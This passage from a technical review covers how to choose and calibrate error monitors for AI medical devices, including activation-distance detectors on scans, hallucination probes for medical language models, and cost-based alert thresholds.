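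An experiment on chest X-rays gives better evidence of the cause. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and then added small squares to the images. The monitor detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, the monitor detected dark squares better. The features the networks had learned therefore affected which artefacts the monitor detected best.

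The two-activation example shows why a large colour change can get a low score. Skin lesions vary in colour, so directions that encode colour may have a high variance in the training data, like the first axis. A shift of 2 scores only 1 along that axis but 16 along the second. A shift along the first axis would have to be 8 to score 16. Anthony and colleagues found that directions sensitive to artefact colour tended to have higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The correlation is moderate, so other causes probably contribute.

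The variance explanation fits the difference between the two families of methods. Feature-based methods lost 0.071 of AUROC on average when the colour differed from the lesion's, while confidence-based methods, which do not usually divide by feature variances, lost 0.015. But nearest-neighbour scores don't divide by variance either, and their AUROC still fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on ink. Training images are spread out along high-variance directions, so a shifted image may land close to a training image.

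A confidence-based score with a smaller loss is not necessarily the better monitor. The AUROC of the highest class probability was 0.69 on ink in dissimilar colours, slightly above the 0.64 of the Mahalanobis distance. On colour charts in dissimilar colours, it was only 0.55, compared with 0.95 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Anthony and colleagues recovered much of the loss by removing the five directions that best distinguished similar from dissimilar colours. They identified these nuisance directions on colour charts and tested their removal on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76 for dissimilar ink and barely changed for red ink.

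Deleting the colour directions helps to detect coloured ink because it lowers the scores of familiar images that vary along those directions. Suppose, in the two-activation example, that a familiar image lies 4 from the mean along the first axis and an inked image lies 1 from the mean along the second. Both score 4, so the monitor cannot separate them. Without the first axis, the familiar image scores 0 and the inked image still scores 4. However, the monitor would then miss an artefact that changed only the first axis.

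The repair also has practical limits. Removing ten directions instead of five cut the AUROC for dissimilar ink to 0.59, and the repair made one other method, XOOD-M, perform worse. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and strong variation also lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

Some unfamiliar images shift along low-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis formula is most sensitive. When Di Salvo and colleagues compared tumour slides with breast cell samples, the differences in reconstruction error stood out most in these directions. A manufacturer therefore has to test monitors on the artefacts and conditions its own device is likely to encounter.

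### Choosing the layer

Many developers monitor activations at the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this choice by training networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays without implanted devices, then presenting X-rays with pacemakers. In one network, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two kinds of X-ray with an AUROC of 0.57 at the last hidden layer and 0.75 at the best point, after the 51st of the network's processing steps.

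They also trained networks on men's X-rays and tested them on women's. Detection now worked best after step 44, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 at the last hidden layer. In a test with artificial artefacts, layer weights that worked well for grey squares made white rings harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues later wrote that the best layer for detecting one artefact can be the worst for another.

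These best-layer figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer for each artefact after seeing the results. The Invisible Gorilla study also picked the best settings separately for each artefact type. A manufacturer has to fix the layer before it knows which artefacts a hospital's images will contain. Testing only one layer can also hide a weakness, since at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

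One remedy is to run several detectors at different depths and raise an alert if any of them exceeds its threshold. With four detectors, Anthony and Kamnitsas reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.4% across two tasks, detecting pacemakers and detecting patients of a sex absent from the training data. The best single weighted score reached 68.1%. They tuned the thresholds on these same two tasks, so accuracy in practice may be lower. Adding detectors can also increase false alarms. If each of the four flagged 5% of familiar scans, together they would flag between 5% and 20%, depending on how often they flagged the same scans.

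### Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs

All the AUROCs above measure how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate this task separately from predicting whether an output is correct. For a medical device, predicting correctness is at least as important as detecting unfamiliar images.

The invented bleeding detector gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong. If 30 of those 1,000 scans came from an unfamiliar scanner and the detector got 6 of the 30 wrong, a monitor that recognised the new scanner perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar images. It would flag all 30 scans but catch only 6 of the 50 errors, giving a sensitivity of 12% and a positive predictive value of 20%. It would miss the other 44 errors, perhaps small bleeds on ordinary scans, because those images came from familiar scanners.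 If it gave all 30 unfamiliar scans one score and the other 970 a single lower score, its AUROC for wrong outputs would be about 0.55.

Real artefacts cause errors, but not in proportion to how easily a monitor detects the artefacts. In the skin study, purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the correlation between lost accuracy and Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.39, and this estimate is imprecise because it is based on four colours.

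*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) isolated the effect of artefacts on diagnosis by outlining them in 478 medical images, creating versions without them, and comparing the network's accuracy on each pair. A manufacturer could use the same method to find out which artefacts affect its device's diagnoses.

Distance may not even be a reliable sign of unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that feature-based methods wrongly treat a large distance as proof that an image is out-of-distribution, and that larger models and more data do not fix this. Unfamiliar objects can also lie close to a known class. In *OpenMIBOOD*, most of the robotic instruments landed near the "grasper" class in the network's activations, although the network had never seen them.

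Distance can still track errors well enough to be useful. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) found in *TrustMix* that predictions got worse as the distance grew across their regression and classification tasks, and they say that how useful the signal is depends on this relationship. For a medical device, the manufacturer would have to demonstrate the relationship on adjudicated cases.

### A procedure for choosing the layer and score

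None of these studies sets out a full selection procedure for device makers, but their results support the following one.

1. List the failures that the monitor should detect, such as a new scanner, an implant, an unseen disease or a missed bleed. Collect examples of each, and include artefacts that differ in colour or brightness from what the network looks for.
2. Split the examples by patient and, where possible, by hospital. Use one part to choose the monitor and keep the other for the final test. Leave at least one type of artefact out of the selection entirely.
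3. Compute the mean and covariance at several depths, with and without normalisation. In their 2023 study, Anthony and Kamnitsas generally got better results just after a ReLU step, the part of a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Compare the Mahalanobis distance with a residual score, ViM and the highest class probability. Report the AUROC for each type of failure, because an average can hide a dangerous gap.
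5. Choose the layer and score that perform acceptably on every serious failure. If no single layer does, combine detectors and count their false alarms together.
6. Measure how well the chosen score predicts wrong outputs on adjudicated cases. If it does so poorly, limit its stated purpose to detecting unfamiliar images and use another risk control measure for ordinary errors.
7. Store the layer, mean, covariance and network version together, and repeat the work when the network changes.

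Some signs of a bad choice appear before the final test. If the monitor rates blank images as familiar, or its score mostly follows the overall size of the activations, the distance formula probably fits the data badly. Plots of the training activations against a normal distribution can confirm this. If the AUROC drops sharply when the developer moves the monitor to a neighbouring layer, the original result may have been luck.

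An AUROC well below 0.5 for one type of failure means the monitor rates those images as more normal than familiar ones. Developers should also compare the monitor with a simple check of image brightness. If the two perform equally well, the monitor may be detecting little more than a change in scanner settings.

The location of an artefact can also affect detection. In the surgery benchmark, monitors were poor at detecting light smoke, which often appeared away from the instruments. The network had learned to focus on the instruments, so its activations probably held little information about smoke elsewhere. If no layer responds to a hazard, changing the score will not help, and the manufacturer needs a separate check on the image itself.

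## Choosing a monitor for devices built on language models

Monitors for language models usually rely on probes, which are used to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often call these wrong answers hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or invented. Probes detect hallucinations well above chance on medical exam questions but often do worse on other material. Scores computed without activations sometimes work as well as probes.

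### Building a probe

Suppose a company is developing a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. It runs several thousand questions through the model, saves the answers, and asks pharmacists to label each one right (y = 0) or wrong (y = 1). For every answer it also records h, the activations at one layer and one token position. It then fits the probe's weights, w and b, in

p = σ(w·h + b),

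where p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong and σ, as before, keeps it between 0 and 1.

With only two activations, the fitted values might be w = (1.5, −0.8) and b = −0.5. An answer with activations (1.2, 0.3) then gives 1.8 − 0.24 − 0.5 = 1.06, and σ(1.06) is about 0.74. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the average of

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

as small as possible. For this answer, the expression equals 0.30 if the pharmacist labelled it wrong and 1.36 if the pharmacist labelled it right, so the fit favours high scores for wrong answers and low scores for right ones. A real probe may have 4,096 weights, enough to fit chance patterns in a few hundred answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights.

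More elaborate probes have brought little benefit in medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and raised AUROC by only 0.037 on average. Studies agree less on which layers to read. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a study of financial questions, used a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a monitor that combines readings from several layers. Its AUROC for hallucinations rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three, and barely improved with more.

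Labels are usually the expensive part of building a probe. A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but free text needs experts or another model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers. A human annotator agreed with the model's labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test, the model found 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items. A manufacturer could train a probe on such labels but would need adjudicated cases to measure how well the probe works.

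### Reading before or during the answer

A probe can read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole question but before it has produced any text. A high score at that point lets the device block an answer before the patient sees any of it. As *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) explains, reading at this token tests whether the activations already indicate a coming hallucination. Reading at the last token of the answer tests whether they indicate that the finished answer is unfaithful to its source.

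The answer itself adds some information. In Wang's financial tests, a probe that read before the answer kept most of its advantage over other methods, and averaging activations over the answer raised AUROC by up to 0.04. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the position before the answer with one four tokens later in seven general-purpose models. The early position was significantly better in two of them, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. Neither result survives a Holm correction for testing seven models, which would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, although the paper states that the first does.

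In a long answer, a probe can score every token to locate doubtful passages. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, while probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. A company whose chatbot writes several paragraphs therefore can't rely on labelled one-line answers to train its probe.

Patients' typos are another reason for a monitor not to rely on the activations at a single token. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activations at the misspelt token, and that the change fades within a handful of tokens. A monitor that reads the activations a few tokens later avoids much of this distortion.

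### The medical hallucination study

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on medical models. They gave about 21,000 questions to each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three specialise in medicine, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a general model. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), US licensing exams (MedQA), and two sets based on research papers (PubMedQA).

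The probes read the activations of neurons, the individual units within a layer. The researchers fitted a separate probe at every layer and reported the best one. They read the activations near the start of the answer, but the paper gives the exact position as the last prompt token in one place and the first generated token in another. It is therefore unclear whether the headline scores were available before the answer began. Probes that read only the prompt scored at most 0.02 lower.

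The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper. It shows the AUROC of a score that ranks questions only by the error rate of the question set they came from.

| Model | Share of answers wrong | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Token confidence | Question set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 45% | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.736 | 0.719 |
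| Meditron-7B | 56% | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.497 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57% | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.266 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21% | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.764 | 0.667 |

Probes using 500 randomly chosen neurons from a layer of 11,008 or 14,336 did almost as well as the best probe. Choosing the neurons that individually best separated right from wrong answers helped mainly with sets of fewer than about 50. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry overlapping information about errors. Probes using the whole layer scored lower (0.815 for Llama), perhaps because the extra weights fitted noise. A manufacturer could therefore log 500 values per answer, about one kilobyte, without searching for the most informative neurons.

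The last column weakens the main result for two of the models. Meditron got 74% of the US exam questions wrong but only 5% of the larger PubMedQA set. A score based only on which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.770, close to the probe's 0.796. When the researchers trained and tested Meditron's probe on one exam set at a time, it reached only 0.61 on MedMCQA and 0.58 on MedQA. Llama's probe scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the same sets, so its result doesn't depend on mixing them.

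PMC-LLaMA's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.266, which means that its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Anyone with labelled answers would notice this and reverse the score, which would raise the AUROC to 0.734. The probe's lead over token confidence for that model is therefore about 0.03 rather than 0.50.

### Probes outside their training data

A year earlier, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found the same problem in a general benchmark that mixes question answering, summaries, and texts written from structured data. For one Llama model, 86% of the texts written from data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other outputs. A rule that flagged all of these texts and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, while the leading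 detector reached 0.73 to 0.75.

The researchers then tested detectors on tasks and data not used in training. A linear probe's score fell from 0.80 on the mixed benchmark to 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The more complex methods also scored close to chance.

Later results are less uniform. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector that converts each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token and measures how uncertain that prediction is. The detector averaged 0.848 across 12 transfers between general question sets and never fell below 0.79, while an older probe, SAPLMA, averaged 0.678. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that direct transfer is difficult but that simple probes can be recalibrated quickly to a new domain. A manufacturer would still need labelled answers from that domain.

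Probes have transferred unevenly between medical datasets. In tests by Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama's probe scored 0.76 when trained on MedMCQA and tested on MedQA, but only 0.63 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions. Most of Meditron's transfer scores were near 0.5. When Mishra and colleagues moved probes from US licensing questions to two other medical question sets, AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21. Rewriting the questions in the licensing exam's format did not reduce the larger loss. By elimination, they suspect that the loss comes from how the exam's writers wrote the wrong options.

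*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that probes for software that picks items on web pages became much less accurate when the researchers presented the same list of actions in a different text format. A manufacturer that edits the hidden instructions around a patient's message should therefore retest its probe, as it would after a model update.

### From exam questions to patients

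Exam questions are convenient for research because each has one agreed answer, but they differ from clinical text in ways that affect a probe. People write the wrong options in an exam to be plausible, whereas a deployed model makes its own mistakes. Its answer may also be partly right, omit a warning, or be correct in general but wrong for the patient.

*CuraView* (2026) used Meditron-7B to write hospital discharge summaries for 25 patients and a separate detection model to check them. The detection model flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them for invented facts. No physician confirmed these figures, so they are only a rough estimate. An exam-trained probe has seen no examples of this kind of error, where a sentence may be medically sensible but describe something that never happened to the patient.

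Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of clinical language more directly. They had a language model rewrite 500 US exam questions, with right and wrong answers, as patients' messages, clinical notes and casual posts. Probes trained on textbook wording averaged 0.775 on textbook questions and about 0.10 less on the other three styles. The probes did worst on clinical notes for all four models. Training on all the styles together recovered 0.06.

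The researchers also tested their probes on 84 real questions that members of the public had posted online and clinicians had answered. The AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models and 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones. The probes judged answers supplied by the researchers rather than answers generated by the models, so the test still differs from monitoring a chatbot. The researchers warn that an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 is too low for patient-facing safety monitoring.

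The probes tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. This weakness is especially relevant to medicines, because a false alarm on a sentence such as "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" could lead the device to withhold a necessary warning.

Monitors have scored higher on freely written text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues included health conversations in their tests of long answers. Their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. But the probe detects invented names, dates and citations, so it may miss bad advice that contains none.

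Ant Group's monitor targets errors closer to those a medicines chatbot might make. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a version that checks a medical model with 100 billion parameters for wrong doses, unsuitable drugs and treatments unsafe for a particular group of patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.853, but detected only 12% of harmful answers when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe ones. None of these studies tested a probe on messages or notes from a device in clinical use.

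### Probes against output confidence

Averaging a model's token probabilities over an answer gives a confidence score without access to its activations. Roy and colleagues compared this score with probes on 500 general-knowledge questions. The confidence score did better than the probes in all five models with 410 million or more parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the five, the confidence score reached 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The largest gap between the two methods is 0.101 in the results table, but 0.157 in the abstract.

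The paper describes timing as the probe's remaining advantage, because the confidence score requires a finished answer. That advantage is limited. Before the answer began, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.630, which is weak grounds for blocking a patient's question. By that point the model has also calculated probabilities for the first token, so a manufacturer could use those as an early confidence score, although they may be a poor guide to the rest of a long answer.

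Other comparisons favour the probe, at least against simple confidence measures. In the medical study, probes beat token confidence in all four models, even after the misleading scores were reversed. Mishra and colleagues also found probes clearly better than token uncertainty, but for their two larger models, a simpler method worked equally well: asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes". Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, usually got better results from activations than from output uncertainty, but not with Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model they tested.

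The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Roy and colleagues had 500 labelled answers per model, while Vankadaru and colleagues had about 21,000. The choice of baseline also matters, because token probabilities and a model's rating of its own answer can give quite different results.

Wang tested how well probes and output scores detect confident errors, which matter most for safety. He asked the model each financial question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On the main question set, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. In separating these from the correct confident answers, probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, and the best output score reached 0.55 to 0.63. With one model, reviewing the 20% of all answers that the probe ranked riskiest would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 37% for the model's self-rating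 and 20% for random selection.

In the same study, Wang trained a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing about finance or language. The probe still scored 0.625 in a pilot because the activations reflected surface features of the text. A probe that scores 0.65 on a manufacturer's data may therefore be detecting little more than the length or wording of the question.

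### Detecting an error and correcting it

If one direction in the activations separates wrong answers from right ones, a developer might try to correct the model by pushing its activations the other way. This is called steering. At a chosen layer, the software replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Roy and colleagues steered each of seven models at six strengths and corrected none of the wrong answers. They steered at only one layer and one token position, so steering at more layers or positions might work better.

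Vankadaru and colleagues tested steering on medical questions, using the neurons most associated with hallucination and two overall directions in the activations. Steering the chosen neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit. Some of the PubMedQA tests contained fewer than 50 wrong answers and may have been too small to detect an effect, but the larger exam sets showed none either.

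A probe can predict errors from activations that accompany them but do not cause them. In that case, changing those activations would not prevent the errors.

Steering works in some settings. In the web-page study, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, steering activations along a probe's direction cut hallucinations by up to 85% but also turned 7% of valid choices into hallucinations. Most of the benefit disappeared when the list format changed.

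Ant Group used its medical monitor to trigger a different correction. When the risk score rises, the software compares the model's next-token scores with those of a second version trained on harmful medical advice, and favours tokens that the harmful version scores lower. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, this turned 12.6% of wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into uncertain ones. It also made 1.8% of safe answers wrong or uncertain.

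Whether the correction helps overall depends on how often the device errs. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the correction works at the same rates. It would make about 6 of the wrong answers safe and another 6 uncertain, but it would also make about 17 of the 950 safe answers wrong or uncertain. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a similar problem in multi-step reasoning, where one probe-triggered repair made correct answers wrong almost as often as it fixed wrong ones.

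A more cautious design generates a second answer and checks that too. Suresh and colleagues had their system withhold a response only if the probe flagged both attempts. On average, this reduced the share of withheld responses by 24.5% compared with withholding after the first flag, and the responses users saw were about as reliable. The tests used general questions, so a medical manufacturer would have to repeat them with medical ones.

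### Choosing a monitor for the device

This evidence can justify a monitor that withholds an answer or sends it for review, if the manufacturer shows that the monitor works in the device. It does not support relying on a probe to correct answers automatically. A manufacturer that wants to claim automatic correction as a risk control measure would need to count the answers that correction makes worse as well as those it fixes.

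The manufacturer should train and test the probe on the device's own traffic. For the diabetes app, that could mean recorded conversations for which staff have checked the glucose value the app stored against the patient's meter. As with scans, the manufacturer should split the data by patient. Wang found that putting questions about the same document in both the training and the test data raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

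A test of an activation probe should compare it with token confidence, the model's rating of its own answer, and a rule that uses only the type of request, such as dosing or side effects. The test should report results for each request type separately. If the probe is no better than token confidence, the manufacturer should use token confidence, which is simpler and may be available through a vendor's API. If the two catch different errors, the manufacturer can combine them.

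Manufacturers without access to their model's activations can instead pass the question, any source text and the finished answer through a second, open-weight model and read that model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that checks whether an answer is faithful to a supplied passage. It could suit a device that summarises patient records, but the second model adds computing time, and the manufacturer must also validate it.

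## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

The manufacturer has to decide how high a monitor's score must be to trigger a case alert. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and can make them less attentive. The best setting depends on how often the device errs and how serious the consequences of a missed error are. Drift alarms have their own error rates, which are a matter for post-market surveillance.

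### How the device's error rate changes the alerts

Suppose a group of hospitals sends 10,000 head CT scans a month through the bleeding detector. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| Device error rate | Wrong outputs | Real alerts | False alarms | All alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 475 | 875 | 46% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
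| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 499 | 515 | 3% |

As in the first section's example of 1,000 scans, a smaller share of alerts are real when the device is more accurate. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, real alerts drop from 400 to 80, while false alarms rise slightly.

The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that an alert is real = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × odds that the output is wrong.

For this monitor, the first factor is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. When the device errs on 5% of scans, the odds of an error are 1 to 19, so the odds that an alert is real are 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. When the device errs on 1% of scans, the odds that an alert is real are 16 to 99, a probability of 14%.

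For half of the alerts to be real at a 1% error rate, the factor would have to be 99. With the same sensitivity, the monitor could flag only 0.8% of correct outputs, a specificity of 99.2%. Current monitors can fall far short of a factor of 99. Ant Group's medical monitor reached only 12 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would raise 12 real alerts and 99 false ones.

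An error rate of 5% is realistic for devices that detect intracranial bleeding. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a pooled specificity of 95.3%. A device with those figures gets about 5% of scans wrong, regardless of how many contain a bleed.

Performance in routine use can be worse. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) describes a detector that a remote reading service ran on 61,704 consecutive scans. The detector was wrong on 8.3% of them. Its specificity was 92.1%, but only 2.7% of the scans contained a bleed, so 21.1% of its bleeding flags were correct. A monitor would add its alerts to the device's own false positives.

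### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, given the monitor's score. We assume for now that a reviewer who receives an alert always finds the error if there is one. C_false is the cost of checking an output that turns out to be correct, and C_miss is the extra cost of letting an error through instead of catching it.

If the monitor raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. An alert is therefore worthwhile when

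(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a missed error does as much harm as losing 200 minutes, the monitor should raise an alert whenever the probability of error exceeds 5 / 205, or 2.4%, even if the output is very probably correct.

Medical statisticians use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether acting on a test does more good than harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same rule, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* equates a 5% threshold with a ratio of 19 to 1. In the bleeding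 example, the ratio is 40 to 1.

The harm from a missing alert is set at only 200 minutes, even though the error could be a missed brain bleed, because a radiologist reads every scan and will catch many of the device's errors without an alert. If an error that got past the radiologist did harm equivalent to 2,000 minutes, and the radiologist caught 90% of errors unaided, the expected harm from a missing alert would be 200 minutes. If nobody checked the device's output, the expected harm would be the full 2,000 minutes and the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

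The harm from an error also depends on the output. A wrong "no bleeding" can delay treatment, while a wrong "bleeding" may lead only to an unnecessary consultation. If a wrong "bleeding" wastes 20 minutes, the threshold for those outputs is 5 / 25, or 20%. A single threshold for both outputs would either miss too many bleeds or raise too many alerts about minor mistakes.

The time lost to a false alarm is easier to measure. In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan without a bleed when the software wrongly flagged it, and 8 minutes 38 seconds when it did not. Over 4,464 wrongly flagged scans, the extra minute adds up to about 77 hours in 14 months. Some of those scans may have been harder to read anyway, so the flags may explain only part of the difference. If a false alarm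 takes one minute, the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

### Turning a score into a chance of error

The rule requires a probability, but a feature-distance score isn't one, and a probe's output may be badly calibrated. To estimate one, the developer can group adjudicated cases by score and count the errors in each group. The invented figures below group the 10,000 scans from the device with a 5% error rate in this way, and assume time losses of 5 and 200 minutes.

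| Monitor score | Scans | Wrong outputs | Chance of error | Cost if silent (minutes) | Cost if alerting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 875 | 400 | 46% | 80,000 | 2,375 |
| High | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 10,000 | 4,750 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 6,000 | 9,850 |
| Lowest | 6,125 | 20 | 0.3% | 4,000 | 30,525 |

Alerts are worthwhile in the top two groups. The original threshold flagged only the first group, so the manufacturer should lower it to include the second. This would catch 50 more errors a month, but it would raise the number of alerts from 875 to 1,875 and cut their positive predictive value from 46% to 24%. The 2.4% applies to the least suspicious scan that triggers an alert, and the average alert is much more likely to identify a real error.

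A threshold that suits one version of the device may not suit the next. Suppose the device's error rate falls to 1%, while the score distributions for wrong and for correct outputs stay the same. The chance of error in the "high" group then drops from 5% to 1%, so the monitor should stop flagging that group. The same can happen when a manufacturer moves a monitor to a hospital where the device errs less often.

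Checking a low threshold also takes many cases. If the true error rate in a group is 2.4%, a sample of 1,000 adjudicated scans will usually contain between about 15 and 34 errors, giving a measured rate between 1.5% and 3.4%. A sample of 100 scans would contain two or three errors on average, too few to show which side of the threshold the group is on.

### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

A monitor can raise case alerts without reading the device's activations or other internal values. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, in which five separate neural networks look for bleeding in the same scan as the device. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the device's answer.

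The researchers trained the five networks on 18,370 public head CT studies, each a patient's full set of images from one examination. They then tested the monitor on 2,919 studies from their own hospital, using an FDA-cleared detector and an open-source one. For the cleared detector, the monitor issued a low-confidence alert if no more than two of the five networks agreed with a "bleeding" output, or if none agreed with a "no bleeding" output.

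Fang and colleagues recalculated the results for patient groups in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans contain a bleed. They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms. The gain appears to be relative to the accuracy of that type of output, and the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. The last two columns give both as approximate numbers of scans, based on this reading and the study's other counts.

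| Device output | Scans with a bleed | Relative accuracy gain | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 scans | False alarms per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 80 | 90 |
| Bleeding | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 100 | 45 |
| Bleeding | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 110 | 14 |
| No bleeding | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 230 | 110 |
| No bleeding | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 110 | 130 |
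| No bleeding | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 40 | 140 |

When bleeds are rare, a larger share of the device's "bleeding" outputs are wrong, so alerts about them are more often real. At 5% prevalence, more than half of these outputs are false positives. "No bleeding" outputs become more accurate as bleeds become rarer, reaching 93% at 15% prevalence and 98% at 5%, so alerts about them are more often false. The benefit of alerts about these outputs clearly outweighed the false alarms only at 30% prevalence. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), concludes that when bleeds are rare, false alarms about negative outputs often outweigh the improvement.

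That conclusion depends on how much weight missed bleeds and false alarms are given, which the comparison of percentages leaves out. In the last row, 40 corrected errors at 200 minutes each are worth 8,000 minutes, while 140 false alarms at 5 minutes each take 700. Under those assumptions, the alerts are worthwhile even in the least favourable group. They would not be worthwhile for a hospital that valued avoiding a missed bleed at less than about 18 minutes, but few would value it so low.

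The gains are also upper limits, because Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a flagged case would always get it right. No radiologists responded to alerts in this part of the study. Even so, judging from the figures, the alerts caught only about a third of the false positives and a fifth of the missed bleeds.

All five networks agreed with the detector on 138 (23%) of its 592 errors. The study's totals show that 117 of these were missed bleeds and 21 were false positives. Most involved very subtle bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding. The system would have indicated to the radiologist that these wrong outputs deserved more confidence, which is worse than giving no indication.

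An activation monitor has to improve on this five-network design, which a hospital could run alongside a commercial device without the manufacturer's help. The hospital would need enough computing power for five extra networks and labelled scans to train them, although the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000 studies. An activation monitor reuses numbers that the device has already computed, so it should need less computing power, but it requires access to the device's internals.

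A fair comparison would give both monitors the same scans and allow each the same number of alerts. The activation monitor would have to catch more errors, or as many with fewer resources. Catching some of the 138 errors that the five networks agreed with would be particularly valuable. Fang and colleagues did not test an activation monitor, so the study doesn't show whether one would.

The threshold matters for the rival design too. When the researchers also flagged negative outputs on which one or two of the five networks agreed with the device, unnecessary reviews increased. In the 2026 brief, the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race. A manufacturer should therefore check the error and alert rates in each group before setting one threshold for everyone.

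### What the cost rule leaves out

Both the cost rule and the Stanford calculation assume that reviewers respond perfectly to every alert. In practice, many alerts may make reviewers less attentive, an effect called alert fatigue or, for bedside equipment, alarm fatigue.

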